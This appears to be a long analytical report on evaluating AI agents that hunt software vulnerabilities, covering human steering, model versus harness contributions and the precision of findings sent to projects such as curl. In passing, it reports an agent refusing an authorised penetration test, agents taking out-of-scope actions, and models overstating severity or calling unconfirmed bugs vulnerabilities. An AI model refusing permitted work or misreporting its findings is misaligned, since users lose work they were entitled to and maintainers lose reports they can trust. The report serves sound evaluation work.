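
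Practitioners disagree about how much method an agent needs. In *The Augmented Auditor* (2026), Tellier and Vincent, two penetration testers at the security company Synacktiv, say that people must supply the methodology because an agent without clear instructions "goes in every direction". They turn an auditor's routine into six steps for the agent to follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs (flaws that break a program's intended rules without crashing it) and found that the simplest methods worked best.

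The difference may come from the models. Tellier and Vincent prefer to run open-weight models on their own computers to keep clients' code private, and a weaker model probably benefits more from a fixed routine. They also want to limit the cost per vulnerability, so they narrow down the code with a conventional analysis tool before the model reads any. Neither result shows that expert methods help or hurt in general.

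In other projects, an expert takes part throughout. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes a staged harness at the security company Quarkslab that found flaws in FreeRDP, an open-source remote-desktop program, that could be combined to run an attacker's code. A researcher validated the findings and guided the process, so the result should be grouped with Calif's session rather than Anthropic's one-request searches.

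McIntosh's Windows hunt falls somewhere in between. He started Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, with an empty directory and a goal. The first confirmed flaw came after 76 minutes, with what McIntosh calls "some human still required". About an hour of that went into setting up the environment and 13 minutes into reading the reconstructed code. An evaluator who supplied a finished environment might report about 15 minutes for the same discovery. At 76 minutes, an agent had confirmed the flaw only by reading the code, and there was no working proof.

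McIntosh then repeated the search with open-weight models. GLM found the flaw unaided, and most of the others needed a little help. This is close to the comparison an evaluator wants, since the target stayed the same while the help varied. But by then McIntosh knew where the flaw was, and even a vague suggestion from someone who knows that can reveal more than they intend, for example by coming just when the agent is about to abandon the right routine.

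### What novices contribute

Greg Otto, a CyberScoop journalist with no coding experience, found a flaw in a WordPress plugin installed on more than 40,000 sites. He used two free models and took six hours, according to *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026). The flaw lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. A third party validated it within 24 hours of his report.

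Otto's case shows why "a novice did it" and "the AI did it alone" are separate claims. One of the models, Gemini Flash 3.8, suggested looking for an active, trusted but complex tool, and pointed him towards file-management plugins. Otto picked the plugin, installed it, opened its code and searched for the terms the model had given him, without knowing what they meant. Most of the expertise came from the model, but at that stage it only gave advice and Otto carried out every action, which is a low level of autonomy (A1 on the scale by Lbath and colleagues).

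The Anthropic engineers who woke up to a working exploit had no formal security training either, but they made only one request. Both cases show that people without security expertise can now get real findings, but only the engineers' case is evidence of autonomous discovery. The targets also differed, since a flaw in one of thousands of WordPress plugins is usually much easier to find than one that lets an outsider run commands on a hardened system.

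In a log of interventions, the content of a message matters more than the job title of the person who sent it. A practical test is whether a novice could have written the message. Anyone can restart a crashed tool, tell an agent to continue or ask it to check its report, but in Calif's session, noticing that a plan relied on something a remote attacker couldn't do took security knowledge. An evaluator can label each intervention as general or expert alongside its type. If a run succeeded with general interventions only, the evaluator could probably automate most of them, and the result is better evidence of what the agent can do than a run that needed three expert corrections.

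The label doesn't measure how useful the message was. The tester who told the model to switch applications needed little expertise, but that instruction led to access to the internal network. Experts can also be confidently wrong, and an agent may follow their advice.

### A randomised test of steering

A proper test would hold the model, harness, target and budget constant and randomly assign steering to some of the runs. This is easier with agents than with people, because an evaluator can save an agent's run and continue it several times from the same point.

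Suppose an outside party plants one flaw in each of 40 programs and keeps the locations secret. The evaluator freezes the harness and starts an agent on each program with the same one-sentence instruction. When the agent first stops, or after an hour at the latest, the harness saves the whole environment and the agent's context. It then makes three copies and assigns each one at random to a type of steering:

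- Neutral: the harness sends "Continue" whenever the agent stops.
- Novice: a person without security training may write whatever they like.
- Expert: an experienced security researcher may do the same.

The neutral copy needs its automatic message because some agents stop to offer further help, as GPT-5 did in METR's unattended runs. Without this message, the test would measure the benefit of getting any reply at all. The experts and novices see only what the agent has seen, and the evaluator assigns them to programs at random so that the best expert doesn't get the easiest programs. Each person has a fixed number of minutes per run, and the agent's clock stops while it waits for a response.

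Every copy stays in its assigned group in the analysis, even if the person did not intervene. People tend to step in when a run is going badly. If the evaluator moved the untouched runs into the neutral group, that group would gain runs that were already going well, and steering would look worse than it is. Graders should judge the findings without knowing which group they came from. They should also record false reports and out-of-scope actions, because steering may improve one outcome and worsen another.

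Suppose the expert copies prove the flaw in 18 of the 40 programs and the neutral copies in 10. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points (45% minus 25%). If both copies succeeded on 8 programs, the expert copy alone succeeded on 10 and the neutral copy alone on 2. McNemar's test, which Yu and colleagues used to compare out-of-scope behaviour, depends only on those 12 programs. If steering made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

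An evaluator who can't copy runs needs more of them. For a test with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of runs in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with steering. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 79 runs per group. Detecting a rise from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, starting from a flaw as elusive as the one in OpenBSD, would take more than 23,000 per group. At up to $20 a run, the two groups would cost about $940,000. The targets should therefore be ones that the agent solves some of the time.

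The same design could vary starting information by telling the agent which component contains the flaw in a randomly chosen half of the programs. If expert steering helps only when the agent lacks this information, the experts were mainly telling it where to look. If steering helps equally in both halves, they were contributing something else, such as better judgement about which plans would work. Testing Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview this way on the same unfamiliar flaws would answer the question that the FreeBSD comparison leaves open.

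The evaluator should also include a group that spends the money for the human on extra unsteered runs. If half an hour of expert time costs $75 and a run costs $20, that money would pay for three more runs. Four runs that each succeed 25% of the time would find the flaw at least once in 68% of cases if their failures were independent, compared with 45% for one steered run. But failures often aren't independent. Under the same model, 12 of the 13 testers who broke into Yu and colleagues' internal network used the same entry point, which suggests that an agent stuck in the wrong place may get stuck there on every attempt.

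## Separating the model's contribution from the harness's

A test of steering holds the model and the harness constant, so it doesn't measure how much each contributes. To measure that, an evaluator has to change one while keeping the other fixed. The result applies only to the particular model or harness that was kept fixed. For example, a model might do far better than its predecessor in a plain loop but only slightly better in an elaborate pipeline. Much of the published evidence also comes from companies that sell the part they credit for the results.

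### A new model in the same harness

Carlini and colleagues report the most striking comparison of this kind. In the Firefox experiment, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181.

The number of attempts is reported only as "several hundred", so nobody can calculate exact success rates. With 250 attempts per model, the rates would be 72% for Mythos Preview and 0.8% for the other model. With 900, they would be 20% and 0.2%. Mythos Preview's rate is about 90 times as high in both cases, but this assumes that the two models had equal numbers of attempts. Several attempts may also have targeted the same flaw, so there may be fewer than 181 exploitable flaws behind the 181 exploits. The target was a test program that imitates one Firefox process without the sandbox that normally contains an attack, so success against the complete browser would be rarer.

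Carlini and colleagues write that they "re-ran" the experiment for Mythos Preview, which suggests that they kept the same harness, although they may have used a newer version of Claude Code or a larger budget. Small changes like these probably wouldn't explain a gap this wide.

Anthropic's crash tests have a clearer denominator. Each model gets one run on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Anthropic grades the worst crash on its five-tier scale, where tier 5 is complete control.

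| Worst crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview reached the two lowest tiers a little over twice as often as the older models. It reached the top tier ten times, and the older models never did. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had been equally good at reaching the top tier, the chance of all ten successes coming from Mythos Preview would have been about one in a thousand.

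The newer model caused roughly twice as many crashes but produced about 90 times as many finished exploits. Those figures come from different targets, but they fit Anthropic's earlier judgement that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller and cheaper model, caused about as many crashes as Opus 4.6, so paying more for Opus would have gained almost nothing at the lower tiers.

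This kind of test can't measure the harness's contribution. People had already prepared those 7,000 entry points, and every model benefited from them. The table doesn't show how many of the 595 crashes depended on that work.

In its account of the Linux run, OpenAI concludes that "stronger models find more vulnerabilities". Fikar estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol found about a fifth as many privilege escalation flaws as the later cyber model, or around 190 compared with 948. Some of that gain may come from security training rather than general ability, because *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026) describes the later model as an unreleased one specialised for cybersecurity. Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The difference matters for forecasting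 because, if general training is enough, every new frontier model will have these skills, whether or not its developer wants them.

OpenNET attributes the Linux work to two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. When a pipeline uses more than one model, an evaluator also has to report which stages used the stronger one, because a better scout might affect the results more than a better patch writer, or the reverse.

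Irregular, an outside evaluator that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, found a smaller gap between two of OpenAI's models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) in FrontierCyber, a test built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The improvement was smaller on the two other suites Irregular ran, so quoting only FrontierCyber would overstate the general difference between the models.

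### A new harness around the same model

The best-known test of a harness comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (December 2025), in which Lin, Jones and colleagues tested ten professionals, six existing agents and their own harness, ARTEMIS, on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent writes instructions for each new task, starts as many sub-agents as it needs and passes their findings to a checking step.

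ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. Existing harnesses such as Codex did worse than most of the professionals. One version of ARTEMIS ran on GPT-5, as Codex did, so the model alone can't explain the difference between them. The cheapest version cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester.

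Not all of ARTEMIS's lead over the other harnesses comes from better searching. Claude Code and one other agent refused the task outright, and a harness that gets a model to cooperate will beat one that doesn't, even if it adds no skill. Running many sub-agents at once also helps on a network this large, but it would help much less with one difficult flaw in one program. ARTEMIS's designers also ran the test themselves, on a single network.

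Other comparisons showed little benefit from extra software. METR tested Claude Code and Codex against its own simpler harnesses and found no significant advantage for either product. Those were general software tasks, so the result may not carry over to security. Anthropic's experiment with logic bugs was a security task, and the simplest of the four methods it tested worked best.

Comparing whole harnesses can't show which part helps. To find out, an evaluator needs an ablation, which removes one part and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a harness for the address-card program has a checker, three sub-agents and a shared memory file. The evaluator runs it complete, then without the checker, then with one agent instead of three, then without the memory file. Every run must have the same budget. If removing the checker frees a fifth of the tokens, the agent should use them for more searching,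 or the test will measure the effect of using fewer tokens.

Each part of the harness also needs to be measured by the outcome it affects. Removing a checker might double the number of false reports without changing the number of real flaws found, and a count of discoveries would not show the difference.

Counts from inside a pipeline give a rough idea of what its validation stage does. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux*, OpenAI's agents identified 2,308 potential flaws in the kernel and reproduced 1,724 of them. Without validation, the pipeline could have passed on another 584 reports, about a quarter of the total, that no agent had reproduced. Some of those may be real flaws that the validators couldn't trigger. The counts also can't replace an ablation, because the agents that flag flaws might be more cautious if nothing checked their work.

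Parts of a harness can also depend on each other. Provos's workflow needs its journal because each agent starts with an empty context. Removing the journal would probably make the workflow fail, but adding it to a single agent on a short task might not help at all. Before calling a part useless or essential, an evaluator should test both removing it from the full harness and adding it to the plain one.

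### Why some researchers credit the model

People who credit the model can point to how little software around the model some of the best results needed. Anthropic reused a loop from earlier searches, changed the model and got far more exploits. Heelan found a Linux zero-day with no harness. Carlini used Claude Code to find five confirmed flaws in four parts of the Linux kernel (InfoQ, 2026).

InfoQ also cites the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who explains that conventional analysis tools produce long lists of hypothetical bugs that people have to sort through at great expense, while fuzzers produce crashes without context, some of which stay unresolved for months. He says an agent can form a hypothesis, test it and explain how an attacker's input would reach the flaw. If the model can do all of that, it already does much of the coordination that developers would otherwise have to write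 into the pipeline.

Elaborate harnesses often make up for a weakness that the next model doesn't have. For example, the strongest models no longer seem to need the Incalmo toolkit. A company might therefore do better to wait for the next model than to spend a year perfecting its harness.

However, even Anthropic's simple harness does some coordination, such as dividing up the files and checking the reports. These steps are so ordinary that they are easy to overlook when assigning credit. Carlini and colleagues see value in such work and advise defenders to start designing "appropriate scaffolds and procedures" with current models, because people need time to learn to use them well.

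### Why others credit the harness

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argues that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that the lasting competitive advantage comes from the system. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which uses AI to find and repair vulnerabilities. He divides the work into scanning a codebase, detecting a flaw in a given piece of code, sorting real reports from false ones, writing patches and, sometimes, building exploits. These tasks need different abilities, and he thinks a well-designed system can do several of them with cheap models.

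AISLE's record is his best evidence. By April 2026 the company had found more than 180 externally validated flaws in over 30 projects, including all 12 flaws fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. It used several families of models, and Anthropic's did not consistently do better than the rest. Provos makes a similar argument, citing his workflow's success with an open-weight model.

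Their position has practical appeal because most organisations can change their harness but can't get early access to a restricted model. The security executive Phil Venables said in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) that companies without Mythos could run an ordinary GPT or Claude model on their code and find plenty of vulnerabilities.

A record of discoveries doesn't show how much AISLE's harness contributed compared with its models, staff or budget. Axios reports that AISLE combines proprietary models with open ones that it has tuned on its own security expertise. Tuning changes the model, so some of what Fort calls "the system" should count as the model's contribution rather than the harness's. In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says that the company matches Mythos at zero-day discovery using widely available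 models. A direct test of this claim would have both systems search the same code with the same budget and no access to each other's findings.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. AISLE sells a system that works with many models, so it gains if buyers think the choice of model hardly matters. Anthropic sells access to models and gains if buyers think they need the newest one. Both have still published evidence against their own interests. Fort released full transcripts, including the failures, and Anthropic told companies without access to Mythos Preview that public models could probably find them hundreds of flaws.

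The two sides also agree on some points. Fort accepts that building exploits may depend more on a frontier model, and Carlini and colleagues call public models "extremely competent" at finding flaws. They still disagree about how much a frontier model adds to discovery, and AISLE ran a test on that question.

### AISLE's test of small models

Fort extracted the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models given the faulty FreeBSD routine found the overflow. The smallest uses 3.6 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole chain of errors, while another model classified the code as robust.

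After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD routine, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran most of the models three times on each version. The table gives the models' correct answers for the FreeBSD routine and Fort's grades for their OpenBSD analyses.

| Model | Flawed FreeBSD routine | Repaired FreeBSD routine | OpenBSD flaw |
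|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |

The results on the repaired code, in the second column, badly weaken those in the first. These six models called the repaired code vulnerable in 12 of 18 runs, and three of them would have scored just as well on the flawed routine by answering "vulnerable" every time. GPT-OSS-120b got every run right, but three correct answers on the repaired code are still compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 63%.

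Fort concludes that ability is "jagged", meaning that no model is best at every security task. That's plausible, but chance may explain some of the changes in ranking between tasks. He graded each OpenBSD analysis from a single answer, and some models were inconsistent when he repeated another test. For example, Qwen3 got that test right three times and wrong once.

The larger problem is that the test doesn't measure discovery. Fort gave the model the right routine and explained that it handles network data, including a length taken from the packet, so almost all of the search was over before the model started. In the address-card example, this would be like giving the agent only the routine that copies names and mentioning that whoever makes the card decides the name's length. On the scale by Lbath and colleagues, the test is closer to validation than to discovery, but without a working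 proof.

Fort acknowledges this, calling the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan and noting that he sometimes included hints. He replies that a good harness also narrows the search, so the model ends up looking at small pieces of code anyway. That is true of Anthropic's harness, which gives each agent one file. But Anthropic's harness also sends agents to files with no flaw in them, and Fort's original test of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws included no such code.

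Suppose a harness passes 10,000 routines to a model, and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A model that finds all 10 but also flags two-thirds of the sound routines would produce 6,660 false alarms, or 666 for every real flaw. The false-alarm rate should be much lower on ordinary code, which looks less like broken code than a repaired routine does. Even at 5%, the model would produce about 50 false alarms for every real flaw.

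Fort draws the opposite lesson from the false alarms, that the system around the model is essential because it has to catch them. He's right that something has to. For a memory error, the harness can run the program under AddressSanitizer and discard any report whose input doesn't cause an invalid memory access. But this check requires an input that triggers the error. If the small model can't write one, the harness will either discard the report of a real flaw along with the false reports or pass the work to a stronger model.

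This also limits his economic argument. Fort writes that a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere will find more than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. At $0.11 per million tokens, the $20,000 that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD would buy about 180 billion tokens from his smallest model. That much coverage would work well for flaws that the model has some chance of recognising, but it wouldn't help with a flaw that the model misunderstands every time. His smallest model failed to analyse the OpenBSD flaw even when he gave it the code.

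He also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave sensible general plans once he described the missing defences, but none found the method Mythos Preview used to get around a limit on the size of the attack. Several suggested alternatives, which he didn't test. None of the models had tools, so the experiment can't show what they would have managed inside a harness.

A fairer test would give each model the whole FreeBSD codebase inside the same harness, with enough budget to search it, and count both the real flaws and the false reports. GPT-OSS-120b might do quite well on this test.

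### Changing both at once

A factorial experiment tests every model in every harness, so researchers can use it to answer questions that they couldn't by varying only the model or only the harness. In this invented example, two models each search the same 100 programs in two harnesses, and each program contains one planted flaw.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 10 found | 40 found |
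| Staged pipeline | 35 found | 50 found |

The model's main effect is the average gain from using the stronger model across the two harnesses. The stronger model finds 30 more flaws than the weaker one in the plain loop and 15 more in the pipeline, so the model's main effect is 22.5 flaws. The pipeline finds 25 more flaws than the plain loop with the weaker model and 10 more with the stronger one, so the harness's main effect is 17.5 flaws.

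The interaction is the difference between the pipeline's two benefits: 10 − 25 = −15. It is negative because the pipeline helps the stronger model less. That could happen if the stronger model already plans its work well, or if the pipeline's fixed order hinders it.

Companies could quote accurate figures from the table that credit only their own product. A laboratory that sells models could quote only the top row, where switching to the new model quadruples the number of flaws found with the same software. If the company sells a harness, it could quote only the left column, where better software more than triples the number found with the same model, and add that the pipeline closes 25 points of the 30-point gap between the models.

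The model's main effect is larger than the harness's by 22.5 − 17.5 = 5. This equals the difference between the stronger model in the plain loop (40) and the weaker model in the pipeline (35). Determining which matters more therefore requires comparing those two set-ups, and most published results leave one of them out.

In this example, 100 programs are too few to settle the dispute. If the four results were statistically independent, the 95% margin of error on the 5-point difference would be about 13 points. Each main effect would have a margin of about 9 points, so both would be clearly real. The interaction would have a margin of about 18 points, larger than the interaction itself. Detecting a true interaction of 15 points with 80% probability would take about 280 programs per cell. Using the same programs in every cell usually lowers that number, because some programs are hard for every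 combination of model and harness.

The interaction also depends on whether gains are measured as differences or ratios. Suppose the stronger model had found 65 flaws in the pipeline instead of 50. The pipeline would then add 25 flaws for each model, and the interaction would be zero when measured in differences. But it would multiply the weaker model's total by 3.5 and the stronger model's by only 1.6, so the weaker model would still benefit more when measured in ratios. An evaluator should choose the measure before seeing the results.

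Whether the model or the harness matters more depends partly on which ones are compared, so even a large experiment wouldn't establish that models in general matter more than harnesses. Two models released a year apart will usually differ more than two released a month apart, and a plain loop will differ more from a pipeline than from another plain loop. The useful comparison for a buyer is between the upgrades on offer, at their actual prices. For the dispute between Anthropic and AISLE, it would be between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, each tested in both Anthropic's loop and AISLE's system, on code that neither company had searched.

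### One harness for all, or the best for each

An evaluator who only wants to compare models still has to run them in some harness. Even if every model runs in the same one, differences in their scores may not come only from the models, because a harness can suit one model better than another. Developers often train a model together with their own coding product, whose tool formats and workflow may be unfamiliar to a competitor's model.

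The choice of harness can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A finds 30 flaws with harness X and 55 with harness Y, while model B finds 45 with X and 40 with Y. B ranks higher with X, but A ranks higher with Y. If each model uses its better harness, A finds more flaws, 55 to 45.

Testing each model in its best harness gives a closer estimate of what a determined user could achieve. It is the right choice for a safety threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level, where a poor harness could make a dangerous model look safe. However, nobody knows when they have found the best harness. A laboratory may have spent months on the harness for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, and the difference in effort will look like a difference between the models.

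A common plain harness is better for tracking progress from one model to the next, because anyone can repeat the test later. An evaluator with enough resources should also report results from a harness tuned to each model. Each model should get the same tuning effort, such as three days of one engineer's time and 20 practice programs that don't appear in the final test. The evaluator should list those amounts next to the scores and state whether the scores were still rising when the tuning time ran out.

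## Checking and counting the vulnerabilities found

An agent's score depends on which of its claims reviewers accept as real. In November 2026, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, reviewed 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic's opt-in scanning service. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says they judged 41 of the reports (91%) to be real problems of some kind, but only 5 (11%) to be vulnerabilities. The scanner's precision could therefore be given as 91% or 11%, depending on whether an evaluator counts every real problem or only vulnerabilities.

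### From a claim to a confirmed flaw

An automatic oracle is usually the quickest check. For the address-card program, AddressSanitizer can prove in seconds that the error occurs, but it can't show that an attacker could supply a card that triggers it.

A second agent can check a reported vulnerability by reading the report and the code, though it may repeat the first agent's mistakes. In May 2026, curl's developers received a report from a Mythos Preview scan listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, each of which the model had rechecked against the source code. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes that his team spent hours on the list and accepted one, at low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation. For those three, the model had probably read the code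 correctly but misjudged what curl's developers promise users.

XBOW uses deterministic validators, which are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules, instead of a language model to make the final decision on whether a vulnerability is real. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW, quoted in NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, warns against trusting language models "when they tell you there's a vulnerability". Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that Cisco similarly found that telling models to be more careful helped less than making them state claims in a checkable form and then verify them.

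Human reviewers then check the findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that six outside security firms do most of this work for the company. They reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report for the maintainers.

The maintainers then assess each report themselves. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the curl team first labels every report as awaiting assessment, then gives it a severity or marks it as no vulnerability, and reconsiders if someone objects convincingly. Maintainers know best how people use their software, but they aren't neutral judges, because every vulnerability they accept gives them more work. Curl raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities during 2026, so a report it would once have accepted might now count as "just a bug".

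### Why memory errors are easier to confirm

Almost no program is supposed to write outside its buffers, so one oracle can check for memory errors in thousands of programs. Logic flaws have no such shared test, because each program has its own rules. To build an oracle for a login page, someone has to specify which users may see which data. An evaluator could plant a secret in another user's account and check whether the agent can retrieve it, but this would detect only flaws that expose that secret.

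Carlini and colleagues say they concentrate on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify. They also point out that most critical software uses languages that allow such errors, that the easy ones in well-audited code are gone, and that their team has experience exploiting them. These reasons are sensible, but the choice affects which vulnerabilities get published. An unsteered system whose only oracle detects memory errors will report almost nothing else, even if its model is good at finding other flaws.

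Curl's record suggests how much such a system could miss. The project confirmed 81 vulnerabilities from January to mid-November 2026. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) attributes 14 of them (17%) to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. An evaluator who accepted only memory errors would have discarded most of the other 67. Curl's developers have tested for memory errors for years, so these errors probably make up a larger share of vulnerabilities in less polished code.

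This bias also affects how autonomous a system appears. People often have to judge whether a logic flaw is real, so searching for logic flaws seems to need more human help than searching for memory errors. Some of that help is needed because there is no oracle to confirm the flaw, not because the model is weak. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for each type of flaw and state how they checked each type.

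### What the precision figures count

| Findings | Who judged them | Accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's high and critical findings, May 2026 | Mostly outside firms | 1,587 of 1,752 | 90.6% |
| All Claude models' reviewed findings, November 2026 | Outside firms | 6,009 of 6,376 | 94.2% |
| XBOW's closed reports, 2025 | Programs on HackerOne | 641 of 886 | 72% |
| Palo Alto Networks' findings in its own products, 2026 | The company | Not published | About 70% |
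| Anthropic's scan of curl, November 2026 | Curl's maintainers | 5 of 45 | 11% |

The 94.2% comes from Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard. It counts real bugs as valid even if someone else had already reported them or the maintainers are unlikely to fix them, for example because they fall outside the threats the project defends against. Many of the 36 findings that curl called "just bugs" might have counted as valid by that standard, so curl's closest equivalent could be the 91%.

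The reviewed findings aren't a random sample either. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates by 2 November, and the firms had reviewed about 17% of them, prioritizing the most severe. Precision could be lower among the other 31,590. In the curl scan, the model had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity, and minor findings are more likely to fall on the border between a bug and a vulnerability.

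The 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers had not all been validated. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly, without the outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. In all, maintainers had patched 629. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of impact than its true-positive rate, though a slow one.

XBOW's precision depends on how one counts duplicates, meaning flaws that somebody else had already reported. XBOW lists 130 resolved reports, 303 triaged ones (mostly acknowledged but not fixed), 208 duplicates, 209 marked "informative" and 36 marked "not applicable". The 72% figure counts duplicates as genuine. Counting them as failures would lower precision to 49%, too low for even the C1 grade from Lbath and colleagues, and leaving them out gives 64%. Counting duplicates as genuine is reasonable when measuring precision, since the agent did identify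 a real flaw, but they don't belong in a count of new discoveries.

Palo Alto Networks told Axios that about 30% of its results were false positives. If that means 30% of the reports, precision was about 70%. The company found 75 bugs, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, but the margin of error can't be calculated without the number of reports. The false positive rate fell as the company trained the model on the environment being searched, so the later results also reflect that training.

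### How severe the findings are

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. They projected that, if this agreement held for the remaining findings, those would include over a thousand additional critical vulnerabilities.

The larger sample from May fits that projection badly. Mythos Preview had rated all 1,752 findings high or critical, but reviewers confirmed only 1,094 (62%) at either level. Even among the 1,587 valid findings, reviewers can't have given the same severity rating as the model in more than 69% of cases.

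By November, Anthropic's dashboard showed that Claude's severity rating exactly matched the reviewing firm's for 88% of 1,868 findings. That figure covers only firm-reviewed findings on Anthropic's public ledger, which lists those it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic prioritises severe flaws, so a finding that a firm downgraded may be less likely to reach the ledger, which would inflate the agreement rate. Agreement was weaker on the most serious claims. Claude rated 302 of these findings critical, and the firms agreed on 170 (56%). Across all the findings where the ratings differed, Claude's was higher about three times as often as it was lower (169 against 56).

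Maintainers' ratings are lower still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude cannot see. People exaggerate too. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. Evaluators should say whose ratings each severity total uses, and prefer the maintainer's where there is one.

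### How curl's maintainer changed his account

In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four security reports a week. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, wrote that most of them did not identify actual security problems. According to Lbath and colleagues, about 5% of that year's reports were confirmed. Stenberg complained about reports of flaws invented by language models, which he called "AI slop", and the project stopped paying rewards for bug reports.

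He dates the change to around March 2026. In *curl up 2026 summary*, he describes moving from complaints about slop to "high quality chaos". daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of his April post, gives the confirmed share as 15 to 16%, even though the number of reports had doubled again.

His best-known criticism came in May, when he called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing". He was comparing it with other AI tools, which had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. In the same post, he wrote that AI tools find security flaws significantly better than traditional code analysers. Mythos Preview also had a harder task than the earlier AI tools, because they had already found many of the easy bugs.

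By October, Stenberg (2026) reported in *ignore the slop* that slop was "practically gone" and that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. He now objected to their length and poor judgement of severity, though he noted that human reporters also judge severity poorly. Anthropic had also found the first high-severity flaw in curl since 2023. In his weekly email of 14 November 2026, Stenberg said he had joined the scanning programme because of that discovery.

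The scan then produced the 45 findings, of which five were vulnerabilities and 36 were bugs. The team rejected the other four. Three weren't bugs, and the fourth proposed a fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities, and said that curl might leave the programme if the findings stayed so trivial.

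The confirmed share therefore rose from about 5% to 15 or 16%, then fell to 11% for this batch, partly because curl had become stricter. These percentages don't show the main change he describes. In 2025, many rejected reports described problems that didn't exist, while most of those rejected in November described real but minor ones. An evaluator can detect this kind of change by recording why each report was rejected.

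### Human work after the run

Anthropic's scanner sent 45 findings to curl in an automated email. Stenberg then spent several days entering them into the project's tracker, partly by hand, and his colleagues assessed them all. This work doesn't count as steering. Eleven of the findings were still open on 18 November.

The review needed for each confirmed finding is

hours per confirmed finding = hours per report / precision

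If each report takes two person-hours to check, reviewers spend about 2.1 hours per confirmed finding at 94% precision and 18 hours at 11%. Checking the curl batch would have taken 90 person-hours for five vulnerabilities, though the team also learned of 36 bugs worth fixing.

Two hours may be an underestimate. In 2025, assessing a curl report took from a few hours to several days and usually involved several people. By May 2026, more than one report arrived each day. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg saying his wife had raised concerns about his working hours. The team stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July. In October, about ten a day arrived for a time, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 24 October 2026 that he had spent most of that week sorting them out.

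Anthropic says that human triage also limits how fast it can report flaws. At two hours each, the 6,376 reviewed findings would have taken about 12,750 hours, more than six years of full-time work for one person. Some maintainers have asked the company to slow down.

Evaluators should record these hours separately from steering hours. It also helps to separate the hours their own reviewers spend before delivery from those maintainers spend afterwards. Otherwise, an evaluator could appear to save labour by passing unchecked reports to volunteers.

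### The cost of a thousand runs

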